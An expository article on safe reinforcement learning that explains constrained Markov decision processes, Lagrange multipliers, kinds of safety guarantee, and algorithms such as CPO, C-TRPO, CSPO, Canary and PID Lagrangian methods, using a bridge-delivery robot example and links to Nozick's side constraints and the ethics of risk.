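# Ethical constraints on learned agents as quantities kept within limits: methods and guarantees from safe reinforcement learning and control theory

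## How an ethical requirement becomes a number with a limit

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that trains agents to pursue a goal while keeping some measure of harm under a stated limit. It borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines such as aircraft and power plants within their operating range. Researchers developed it mostly for robots and vehicles, and since about 2023 they have also applied it to language models, where the limit applies to the harmfulness of a reply. Many moral requirements on a machine take the same form, in that the machine should do its job while keeping harm to other people below some level. To express such a requirement as a number with a limit, a designer must decide what to count and how much of it to allow. An algorithm can then train an agent to meet the requirement, and a mathematician can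 sometimes prove things about the result.

Most work on ethical behaviour in learned agents does not use limits of this kind. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed the papers published before January 2024 and found that the largest group, with 22 papers, changed the agent's reward so that ethical choices scored higher. When they sorted the literature by type of reinforcement learning, only three papers came under constrained or safe methods. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, observes that putting ethics into the reward fits naturally with consequentialism, the family of moral theories in which only an act's outcomes determine whether it is right. A separate limit on harm has a different moral character, though how different depends on how the limit is defined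 mathematically.

### The constrained Markov decision process

In this field, an agent is any program that repeatedly observes its situation (the state) and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that represents progress on the task. In reinforcement learning, the agent works through many episodes, each a single attempt from start to finish, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. A cost is a second number that represents harm or rule-breaking, and the algorithm tracks it separately from the reward.

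Dargasz gives the example of a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge where people walk. If the robot collides with someone, that person may fall into the river and drown. Delivery earns reward and a collision incurs cost, so the prohibition on pushing people off the bridge is easy to express as a limit on cost. The robot also ought to rescue people who have fallen in, but this duty fits a cost limit less well, because such limits are most natural for things an agent must not do. Dargasz treats the prohibition as a constraint and the rescue as a further task that the agent must learn.

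The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build it from an ordinary decision problem (states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function r) by adding a cost function c and a limit, here written d. For a policy π, the two accounts are

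J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ],

and the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

E denotes the average over all randomness in the world and the policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later terms less weight. Discounting is mathematically convenient but rather odd ethically. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to J_C, while the same collision at the start adds 1. For short episodes, a designer can avoid this by setting γ to 1.

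The most important choice about d is whether to set it to zero. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard when the limit is zero and soft when it is positive. Because costs are never negative, an average of zero requires every episode to have a cost of zero (apart from events of probability zero). A positive limit lets the agent do harm in some episodes as long as the average cost stays at or below d. However, a limit of zero may rule out every useful policy. If people can stumble into the robot's path at any moment, only a robot that stays off the bridge has an expected collision cost of zero.

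### Why a limit differs from a penalty

A designer could instead drop the limit and train the agent on r − βc, which is reward minus a fixed multiple of cost. The coefficient β sets how much reward makes up for one unit of cost, but it does not limit the total cost.

Suppose that on each trip the robot can cross a crowded bridge at once, which earns 1 and jostles one person (cost 1), or wait for the bridge to clear, which earns 0 and costs 0. The limit is 0.25 jostles per trip on average. Under that limit the best policy is to cross at once on a quarter of trips, picked at random. No fixed β leads the robot there. Crossing at once is worth 1 − β, so for any β below 1 the robot always crosses and for any β above 1 it always waits. At exactly 1 every mixture scores the same, and nothing favours a quarter. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023)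 describes the general point as a "scalarization fallacy". A problem with a single combined reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, whereas a problem with a limit may have only a randomised one. (Whether it is acceptable to jostle people by lottery is a matter for whoever set the limit at 0.25.)

Experiments show a similarly abrupt change in behaviour as the penalty weight changes. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that, with a weight of 1, a simulated walking robot in the Ant-Circle task collected reward but incurred very high constraint costs. With a weight of 5, it kept those costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A weight that works for one task also does not carry over to another. In the experiments of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), tasks with high attainable reward needed a larger weight before the agent met its constraint,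 and the same weight often produced very poor behaviour on a low-reward task. Because reward grows as an agent learns, a weight that suits the end of training can also make the penalty far outweigh the reward at the beginning, and the agent may settle early into behaviour that avoids harm but achieves nothing useful.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while penalties discouraged it from entering lava and draining its battery. When reward and penalties were added into one sum, the smallest non-zero lava weight tested, 0.01, already brought lava visits close to the minimum. Combining the terms later in the computation gave a more graded response when the battery penalty was also active. Some of the sensitivity therefore comes from the training algorithm and would not affect every fixed penalty equally. All of these comparisons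 also come from papers that propose an alternative to fixed weights. A patient designer can usually search for a β that works on one task, but has to repeat the search when the task changes.

A penalty on only the excess above d can still leave the agent over the limit. Let p be the share of trips on which the robot crosses at once, and subtract a penalty of ρ(p − 0.25)² whenever p is above 0.25. The robot then maximises p − ρ(p − 0.25)², which gives p = 0.25 + 1/(2ρ). It crosses at once on 30 per cent of trips with ρ = 10 and on 25.5 per cent with ρ = 100. Close to the limit, the penalty rises so slowly that a small overshoot always adds more to p than the penalty removes. *CSPO* (2026) reports that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. It also reports that large coefficients amplify the noise in training and can make the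 agent overcautious. Under extra conditions, certain penalties with a sharp corner at the limit work with a finite coefficient.

The usual remedy is to let the weight move. Define the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The constrained problem can be treated as a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy respects the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals J(π). If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise λ without bound and drive L to minus infinity. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

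In practice training algorithms alternate. They hold λ still and improve the policy on r − λc, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, since the leftover term λd does not depend on the policy. Then they move λ in the direction that lowers L. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C(π) − d), so the step is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. This λ is the Lagrange multiplier. It goes up while the agent exceeds the limit and down while the agent is under it, and it stops at zero. With a limit of zero it can only ever go up, because J_C is never negative.

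The update does not remove the difficulty with randomised policies. In the bridge case, λ rises above 1 while the robot crosses at once and falls back below 1 while it waits. Over many rounds the robot crosses at once the intended quarter of the time, but no single policy during training does so. A designer who stopped training at an arbitrary moment would get a robot that always crosses at once or one that always waits. Neural networks change gradually, which makes the switching less sharp, but the final policy can still break a limit that held on average over training. Designers can also use methods other than multipliers, such as trust-region methods, which keep each change to the policy small enough for its effect on cost to be predictable.

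Feedback control means measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target (the setpoint) and adjusting an input to shrink the difference, as a thermostat does with a heater. A multiplier update is feedback control with d as the setpoint and λ as the input. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it similarly. The agent acts for a fixed stretch of time, then the algorithm compares what the agent has accumulated with a target and raises or lowers the penalty coefficient accordingly. The comparison with a thermostat is imperfect because a cost below the limit needs no correction and λ can stay at zero.

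### Four strengths of guarantee

All of this concerns an average, but the statement that an agent "satisfies its safety constraint" may mean any of several very different things.

The weakest guarantee is an expectation guarantee, J_C(π) ≤ d, which limits only a policy's expected cost. A single episode may exceed the limit, even by a lot, if other episodes fall far enough below it. Wachi and colleagues describe such limits as concerned with the "averaged" performance of safety.

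A high-confidence guarantee bounds the probability that the procedure that produces the policy, working from a finite, possibly unrepresentative sample, returns one that breaks the limit. A designer might set this bound at 5 per cent. The limit can be on average cost. A chance constraint, which is easily confused with this guarantee, bounds the share of episodes in which the agent ever enters an unsafe state. That share cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe visits per episode, so, as Wachi and colleagues show, limiting the expected number also enforces a chance constraint, though somewhat more strictly than necessary.

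An almost-sure guarantee requires the accumulated cost in an episode to stay within d with probability one. One way to pursue this is to give the agent a balance that starts at d and falls with each cost, and to forbid any action whose cost exceeds the remaining balance. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with a suitable adjustment for discounting, this step-by-step rule is equivalent to the limit on the total.

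Forward invariance, a concept from control theory, does not use a budget. The designer defines a safe set of states and shows that a system that starts inside it never leaves. The set must exclude collisions and also any state from which a collision is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so the safe set must exclude the state in which it is 30 metres from a wall and heading towards it at that speed. A control barrier function is non-negative on the safe set, and a controller uses it to correct any action that would take the system out of the set. The proof depends on a model of how the system moves, so the guarantee may fail if the model is inaccurate.

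Two delivery robots show what turns on the choice. The first jostles one person on every trip, at a cost of 1. The second jostles nobody, but on one trip in 1,000 it knocks someone into the river, which the designer has scored at 1,000. The expected costs are

1 × 1 = 1  and  (1/1,000) × 1,000 = 1.

No limit d on the expectation separates the two robots, since a limit of 1 allows both and a limit of 0.9 rejects both. An almost-sure limit of 1 per trip does separate them, because the first robot never exceeds it and the second reaches a thousand times the limit whenever the accident happens.

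A limit on expected cost does restrict how often rare disasters can happen. If average cost is at most 1, an event of cost 1,000 can occur on at most one trip in 1,000, and tightening d to 0.001 would lower that to one in a million. But the tighter limit would also forbid the first robot from jostling anyone on more than one trip in 1,000. A designer who wants to be strict about drowning and relaxed about jostling needs a separate cost and limit for each. The two robots also count as equal only because a drowning is scored at 1,000. Someone who believes that no number of jostles is as bad as a drowning will object to that score, whatever the limit is.

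The second robot's average cost is also much harder to measure. About nine in ten tests of 100 trips would contain no accident and give a measured cost of zero. A multiplier updated from such tests would mostly drift down, then jump when a test contained an accident and gave an average of 10 or more. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that accidents happen on fewer than one trip in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trips in a row without one. High-confidence methods make this uncertainty explicit, but they don't change which quantity is limited. If that quantity is the average cost, the two robots remain equal.

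Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure limits, which give stronger guarantees, usually bring less reward because they leave the agent fewer policies to choose from. They also separate methods by when the guarantee applies. Methods for limits on accumulated cost usually aim to respect them only once training has converged, while methods for step-by-step limits typically try to keep the agent safe during training as well. The difference hardly matters for a simulated robot, but when a robot learns on a real bridge, knocking someone over during training is as bad as doing so afterwards.

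### Side constraints and positive limits

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are limits on action, which he called side constraints, and not a goal to be pursued by minimising the total number of violations. A side constraint forbids certain acts whatever they would achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a case in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent this only by killing B. Minimising violations favours killing B, since one killing replaces three, but the side constraint forbids it. Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives, so the gain to X, Y and Z does not make up for the loss to B, who has only one life.

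A fixed penalty on violations is further from Nozick's view than minimising violations is, because the agent will also commit violations to gain ordinary reward. Whether a limit of zero is a side constraint depends on what the cost counts. Suppose A is a machine and the cost is the number of killings by anyone. Killing B then has a cost of 1, and not killing B has a cost of 3. No policy meets a limit of zero, and a limit of 1 requires A to kill B. If the cost counts only killings that A commits, the costs are 1 and 0, and a limit of zero forbids killing B. The inequality J_C(π) ≤ d is the same in both versions, so Nozick's distinction lies in the cost function, which the designer chooses before any algorithm runs.

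A positive limit d differs from both Nozick's side constraints and the view that violations should be minimised. Like a side constraint, it lets no amount of reward compensate for going over d. Below d, it is more permissive than either view. Once cost has stayed under the limit for long enough, the multiplier falls to zero, and the agent then gains nothing by doing less harm. If more harm brings more reward, the best policy does as much harm as the limit allows, as the robot did when it crossed at once on exactly a quarter of trips. Someone who wanted to minimise violations would try to reduce that fraction, and Nozick would rule out all of those crossings.

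Few philosophers defend side constraints without exception. Nozick himself left room for one where the alternative was "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from the claim that rights hold "to some extent" to the claim that they hold "entirely". Nozick's exception depends on how much is at stake, so a positive limit does not formalize it. A budget of d permits the same amount of harm whether the agent is preventing a disaster or saving two minutes on a delivery.

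A limit above zero is easier to defend when the cost is a risk, because nearly everything useful carries some risk. McKerlie, in *Rights and Risk* (1986, online 2020), says that a morality of rights needs a principled line between risky acts that are too dangerous to permit and those that are acceptable. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, considers the obvious proposal, a right that others not expose us to a risk above some threshold t. This would allow people to make toast despite the tiny chance of burning down a neighbour's house. Smith raises two problems for the proposal, and both also apply to machines.

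One is Russian roulette at very long odds. Suppose t is one in 500,000, and A picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and fires it at B. The risk is one in 600,000, which is under the threshold, but the act is still outrageous. An expected-cost limit has the same defect, because it depends on the size of the risk and not on the reason for taking it. Smith's solution is to distinguish risk in terms of probability from risk in terms of normalcy, and J_C contains only the probability.

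Smith's other problem concerns risk spread over many people. A can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with B, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming B, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A risk threshold for each person can permit the river and forbid the pond, even though the chance that someone downstream is harmed is nearly two in three. A CMDP that limits the expected total number of people harmed does better here. That total is 0.001 for the pond and 1 for the river, so any limit between those figures permits the pond and forbids the river. But the limit would still be met if all the permitted risk fell on B every time. A designer who objects to that has to add a separate limit for each person.

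## A simulated robot trained under a cost limit

A Lagrange multiplier usually brings a policy within its limit only by the end of training, and the robot may exceed the limit many times before then. In 2017 Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel, of UC Berkeley and OpenAI, published *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which introduced an algorithm (CPO) meant to keep every intermediate policy within the limit or close to it. The paper presents CPO as the first general-purpose method to do this for policies such as neural networks. Constrained deep reinforcement learning largely dates from CPO, and researchers still compare new methods with it nine years later.

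### How one update works

CPO improves a policy in rounds. In each round the robot acts under its current policy πₖ, and the algorithm uses the recorded data to choose the next policy, πₖ₊₁. The limit has to hold for πₖ₊₁, but the data were recorded under πₖ, so the algorithm has to predict the cost of πₖ₊₁ before the robot has acted under it.

CPO starts from the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra future cost expected if the robot takes action a in state s once and then returns to its current policy. Averaging the advantage over the states that the next policy will visit would give the exact change in cost. Nobody knows those states in advance, so CPO averages over the states that the current policy visited and calls the result the surrogate cost. The surrogate is accurate for very small policy changes and becomes less reliable as the change grows. CPO builds a surrogate for the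 reward in the same way.

The algorithm therefore also needs a limit on how far the policy may move, and it measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and the current policy πₖ in state s, this is

D_KL = Σₐ π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / πₖ(a|s) ).

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours actions that the current one rarely takes. If a robot brakes half the time in some state, changing to 57 per cent of the time gives a divergence of about 0.01, and changing to never braking gives 0.69. CPO keeps the average divergence over visited states at or below a number δ. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region, where the surrogates are supposed to be reliable.

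Each update then solves this problem:

maximise E[ A_r(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d  and  average D_KL ≤ δ,

where A_r is the advantage for reward, the states come from the current policy and the actions from the new one. If the current policy costs 8 and the limit is 10, the update may choose any policy in the trust region whose predicted extra cost is at most 2.

Because the divergence is an average, limiting it does not restrict every state equally. In a state that makes up 1 per cent of visits, the robot could go from braking half the time to never braking. This would add only 0.007 to the average, even though braking may matter in that state.

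Solving the problem exactly takes too much computation for a network with thousands of parameters. CPO therefore replaces both surrogates with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, and the resulting problem takes little computation to solve. It computes the weight on cost from scratch at every update, whereas a multiplier method carries the weight over from the previous one. A line search then shortens the step until the estimates from the data satisfy both conditions.

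Sometimes a bad step leaves the policy so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region is predicted to satisfy it. CPO then takes a recovery step that ignores reward and moves the policy in the direction that lowers cost fastest.

### The bound on the excess

Achiam and colleagues proved that a policy produced by the update satisfies

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The excess does not build up over successive updates, because each one starts from the current policy's actual cost.

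For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the square root is 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the permitted excess is about 1,400. The limits in the experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. The experiments also used γ = 0.995, which raises the excess to about 5,600. If a robot can incur a cost of at most 1 per step, its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 cannot exceed 100, so the theorem's bound excludes no behavior at these values.

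The value ε = 1 is an illustration, and ε shrinks as the two policies get closer. But the bound keeps the excess under 10 only if ε is below about 0.007. Nobody can calculate ε from the data, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited.

The number is large because the proof has to cover the worst case. A divergence of 0.01 means that the two policies differ in at most about 7 per cent of their action probabilities on average. A discount factor of 0.99 makes roughly the next 100 steps count, so the new policy might act differently about seven times. In the worst environment, each of those actions sends the robot somewhere else for another 100 steps, and every such step can change the cost by ε. The proof counts this difference twice, once for the states the robot no longer visits and once for those it visits instead, and 2 × 7 × 100 gives 1,400. The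 theorem has to hold even where a single wrong turn is irreversible, although a robot that strays over a line can usually walk back.

Later work confirmed that the discount factor is the weak point. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the matching bound on reward becomes infinitely loose as γ approaches 1, even after rescaling the returns to keep them finite. In *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, Dai and Gluzman (2021) note that trust-region methods work best in practice with γ close to 1, where the older bounds justify them least. They replace one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with a coefficient that measures how strongly a change in behaviour shifts the states an agent visits in the long run. If that coefficient were 10, replacing a factor of 100, the excess in the example would fall from 1,400 to 140, which is still far above a limit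 of 10. Computing the coefficient also requires knowledge of the environment that a designer of a walking robot seldom has.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* in fact contains three versions of the update, with different guarantees:

- **A version with a penalty on every change of policy.** If training starts within the limit, this version provably never exceeds it, and reward never falls. Achiam and colleagues did not run it, because its steps would be too small to be practical.
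- **The trust-region version above.** The bound applies to it, provided that the algorithm solves each update exactly and knows every average exactly.
- **The program that trained the robots.** It uses approximations, finite samples and neural-network estimates of the advantages, and no theorem covers it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the CPO bound leaves out estimation error.

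The case for CPO as people actually use it therefore rests on experiments.

### What the robots did

Achiam and colleagues motivate their work with an industrial robot arm that might injure people nearby, but the costs in their simulations are much simpler. In the Circle task, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip across the middle. There are no walls, so only the cost keeps it inside the strip. In the Gather task, it earns a reward of 10 for collecting a green apple and incurs a cost of 1 for collecting a red bomb. The robots are a simple point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with ten controls.

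| Task | Steps per episode | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 |

The limit in Point-Gather is about one bomb every ten episodes. The map holds only eight bombs, so no policy could come close to an excess in the thousands.

The main comparison was between CPO and a multiplier method with the same trust region and settings. A robot trained without the limits exceeded them, which confirmed that they restricted its behavior. In every task, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it close to that level. The multiplier method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. In Ant-Circle, its cost spiked at around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting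 the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations for the point mass but could greatly reduce reward.

In every task except Point-Gather, CPO limited an inflated cost, which was the true cost plus a learned prediction of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. The main results report this inflated cost. Measured by true cost, CPO without the inflation slightly exceeded the limit, and adding the inflation removed almost all of the excess.

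Later tests were less favourable to CPO. *KFCPO* (2025) reports that on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tasks, CPO earned the most reward of any method compared but exceeded the cost limit, with an average cost of 28.05. *CSPO* reports final costs for CPO of 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3 on three navigation tasks and 25.0 on a fourth, all with a limit of 25. These overshoots are tiny compared with 1,400, so the bound is far too pessimistic about CPO, but they are still violations, which CPO was designed to prevent.

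### Steering away from the limit earlier

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute the overshooting to CPO's reliance on noisy estimates of cost and to the fact that the limit has no effect on an update until the policy is already close to it. Their alternative, C-TRPO, changes how the algorithm measures distance by adding a term to the KL divergence. This term goes to infinity as the new policy's cost approaches the limit, so a trust region of any finite size contains only policies within the limit.

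With a logarithmic term of weight 1 and δ = 0.01, one exact update can use up at most about 13 per cent of the remaining gap between the policy's cost and the limit. If the cost is 15 and the limit is 25, the cost could rise to about 16.3, and the next increase would have to be smaller. If training starts within the limit and each update is solved exactly, the policy never breaks the limit. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, under conditions on the policy that simple tables of action probabilities meet, an idealised version with infinitely small steps stays within the limit and reaches the best policy that satisfies it.

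The practical algorithm again has to estimate a policy's cost before the policy acts, so the actual cost can still exceed the limit. When this happens, the algorithm minimises cost until it falls to 80 per cent of the limit, then returns to pursuing reward. Without this margin, training can get stuck at the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. They totalled the excess cost over all of training, which shows violations that a final score would miss. C-TRPO had a notably lower total than the other high-reward methods, and on average across the tasks it finished within the limit, unlike CPO. Even without the 80 per cent rule it accumulated less excess than CPO did with it, so the new distance measure accounts for part of the gain. C-TRPO's results in *CSPO* were more mixed. It finished within the limit on all five locomotion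 tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with costs of 28.3, 28.9 and 34.8, and an average across tasks can hide such overshoots.

*CSPO*'s own method, constraint-sensitive policy optimization, uses a multiplier again and concentrates on recovery after a violation. Suppose a policy is 5 cost units over its limit. If cost falls by 10 units for each unit of change in the network's parameters, the boundary is 0.5 away. If it falls by only 1 unit, the boundary is 5 away. An ordinary multiplier changes the parameters in proportion to how steeply cost falls, so it makes the largest change where the boundary is closest. The policy can then go well past the boundary and start to oscillate.

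CSPO adds a correction based on the estimated distance. While the predicted excess g is positive, it raises the multiplier λ to

λ + α g / ‖∇g‖²,

where ‖∇g‖ is the slope and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess to remove. The resulting extra push is proportional to g/‖∇g‖, the distance to the boundary. The correction comes from a quadratic penalty, but the ordinary multiplier remains in place to remove the small overshoot that such a penalty leaves. The correction vanishes once the policy is back within the limit. The paper proves that the extra term leaves the candidate solutions of the constrained problem unchanged.

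CSPO's average final cost was below the limit on all nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. On the four navigation tasks, it earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. On HalfCheetah, a running task, its return was 2,008, well below the 2,749 that C-TRPO earned within the same limit. The researchers chose α separately for each family of tasks, using 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion.

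The policy generally got back within the limit faster than with an ordinary multiplier. On PointGoal, a navigation task, it took an average of 3.1 training epochs, compared with 7.1, and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, it took 2.3, compared with 20.7. An epoch is 20,000 simulated steps, so on PointGoal the robot still ran for about 60,000 steps with a policy that was over its limit.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) presents a newer trust-region method and reports violation rates below 0.5 per cent on two navigation tasks, with returns close to those of the best competing methods, including CPO.

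### Limiting the chance of a costly episode

All of these methods limit only average cost. Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, extends CPO to limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a level ℓ. In their main experiments, they set the limit on this probability at 2 per cent.

The direct approach would be to count the episodes that exceed ℓ, but a batch of 100 episodes would contain only about two of them at the permitted rate. A stricter threshold leaves even less to learn from. Canary instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large value from the mean μ and standard deviation σ alone:

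P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), for μ below ℓ.

The right-hand side is at most 2 per cent when

μ + 7σ ≤ ℓ.

The mean must therefore be seven standard deviations below the level. About two would be enough for a bell curve, but Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with finite mean and variance.

This condition distinguishes the two delivery robots, which no limit on expected cost could do. The robot that jostles one person on every trip has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so it passes for any ℓ of 1 or more. The robot that knocks someone into the river on one trip in 1,000 also has a mean cost of 1, but its standard deviation is about 32, so it fails for any ℓ below about 222. It would have passed a direct 2 per cent limit on the chance of exceeding ℓ, because its accidents happen on only 0.1 per cent of trips. Cantelli's inequality is stricter here because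 the variance depends on how bad the accidents are as well as how often they happen.

Each Canary update keeps CPO's trust region and limit on the mean, and adds the Cantelli condition. If no policy in the trust region can meet the limit on the mean, the algorithm first moves towards meeting that limit. If only the Cantelli condition cannot be met, the algorithm moves towards meeting it while keeping the mean within its limit.

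Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times in three simulated environments. In EcoAnt, an ant runs and its cost is the energy it uses. PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a four-by-four grid with icy tiles to avoid. For CPO, each episode whose cost exceeded ℓ counted as a cost of 1. Another method, CVaR-CPO, limited the average cost of the worst 2 per cent of episodes.

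| Environment and level ℓ | Method | Episodes above ℓ | Runs that met the 2% limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, 150 | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal, 100 | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
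| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

The figures cover the second half of training. Canary had the fewest costly episodes in every environment, but it earned less than half of CPO's reward in two environments. In PointGoal and IcyLake, about one Canary run in eight still exceeded the 2 per cent limit.

The inequality does not guarantee the results in EcoAnt and PointGoal, where every run settled at a point that still violated the Cantelli condition. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations below ℓ in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, not the required 7. Most of these runs met the 2 per cent limit anyway, because the inequality allows for worse distributions than the ones that occurred. Some such allowance was clearly necessary, since a bell curve with EcoAnt's mean and standard deviation would have put the chance of exceeding ℓ at around one in a billion, and the observed rate was about two million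 times higher.

Canary's bound also has the same weakness as CPO's. Its guarantee on the worst excess after an update contains the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)², with a separate discount factor for cost. Tangri and Calliess set that discount factor to 1 in their experiments, which avoids discounting late harm but leaves the bound with no finite value.

Canary's estimates are stable only when most episodes incur some cost, as they do when the cost is energy use. The robot that knocks people into the river would usually complete a batch of 100 trips without an accident. Its measured mean and standard deviation would then both be zero, so it would pass even though its true values fail the condition.

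## A penalty weight adjusted by a feedback controller

A Lagrange multiplier can react too slowly to keep a policy within its limit, as it did when the simulated ant learned to run. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) keeps the multiplier but adjusts it with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, one of the most widely used designs in control engineering. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this method, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses it to train a driving agent.

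### Why adding up violations makes the cost oscillate

The usual update adds a small multiple of the excess cost, J_C − d, to the multiplier at each step. The multiplier is therefore proportional to the sum of all the excesses so far, unless it has hit zero at some point. Engineers call this integral control because the rule responds to a running total of past errors.

Suppose the limit is 25 and four successive policies have average costs of 45, 35, 25 and 15. The excesses are 20, 10, 0 and −10. With a gain (the multiple applied to the error) of 0.01, the weight on cost is 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The fourth policy's cost is 10 below the limit, yet the weight is the same as when the cost was 20 above the limit. If the cost stayed at 15, the weight would take two more rounds to reach zero, and the agent would give up reward unnecessarily until then. Once the weight is low, the agent's pursuit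 of reward raises the cost again, and the weight starts rising from near zero only after the cost has crossed the limit.

In the example, the weight peaks just as the cost falls to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself peaks. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag in their training runs and describe it as characteristic of badly tuned integral controllers.

The delivery robot at the crowded bridge shows where the cycle comes from. It crosses at once on a share p of trips, which gives an average reward of p and an average cost of p, and the limit is 0.25. If training changes p gradually, p rises at the rate 1 − λ and λ rises at the rate α(p − 0.25), where α is the integral gain. Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

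p″ + α(p − 0.25) = 0,

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The share p swings around 0.25 for ever and never settles there.

For a policy with many parameters x and an excess cost g, the equation becomes

x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0.

The matrix A acts as friction and comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. In the robot's case both are linear in p, so A is zero. Training settles if A is positive definite, meaning it resists motion in every direction, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

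### The proportional and derivative terms

The PID rule sets the weight to

λ = max(0, K_I · I + K_P · Δ + K_D · ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess, I is the running sum of excesses (never allowed below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. The designer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

With K_P also at 0.01, the proportional term adds 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 to the earlier weights:

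| Policy | Cost | Excess | Integral only | Integral and proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The weight starts twice as high, when the violation is worst, and ends half as high. For the bridge robot, a proportional gain of β supplies the missing friction:

p″ + βp′ + α(p − 0.25) = 0.

The swings now die away, and they don't occur at all if β is at least 2√α. The robot settles on a single policy, crossing immediately on a quarter of trips. It never reached this policy with the plain multiplier. In the general equation, the new term adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A. This matrix is positive semidefinite and resists only policy changes that alter g.

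The integral term is still necessary. The robot stays at 25 per cent only if λ is 1, but the excess there is zero, so a proportional term alone would give λ = 0. With β = 20 and no integral term, the robot would settle at 30 per cent. A quadratic penalty with ρ = 10 leaves the same overshoot, because its slope is proportional to the excess, just as the proportional term is.

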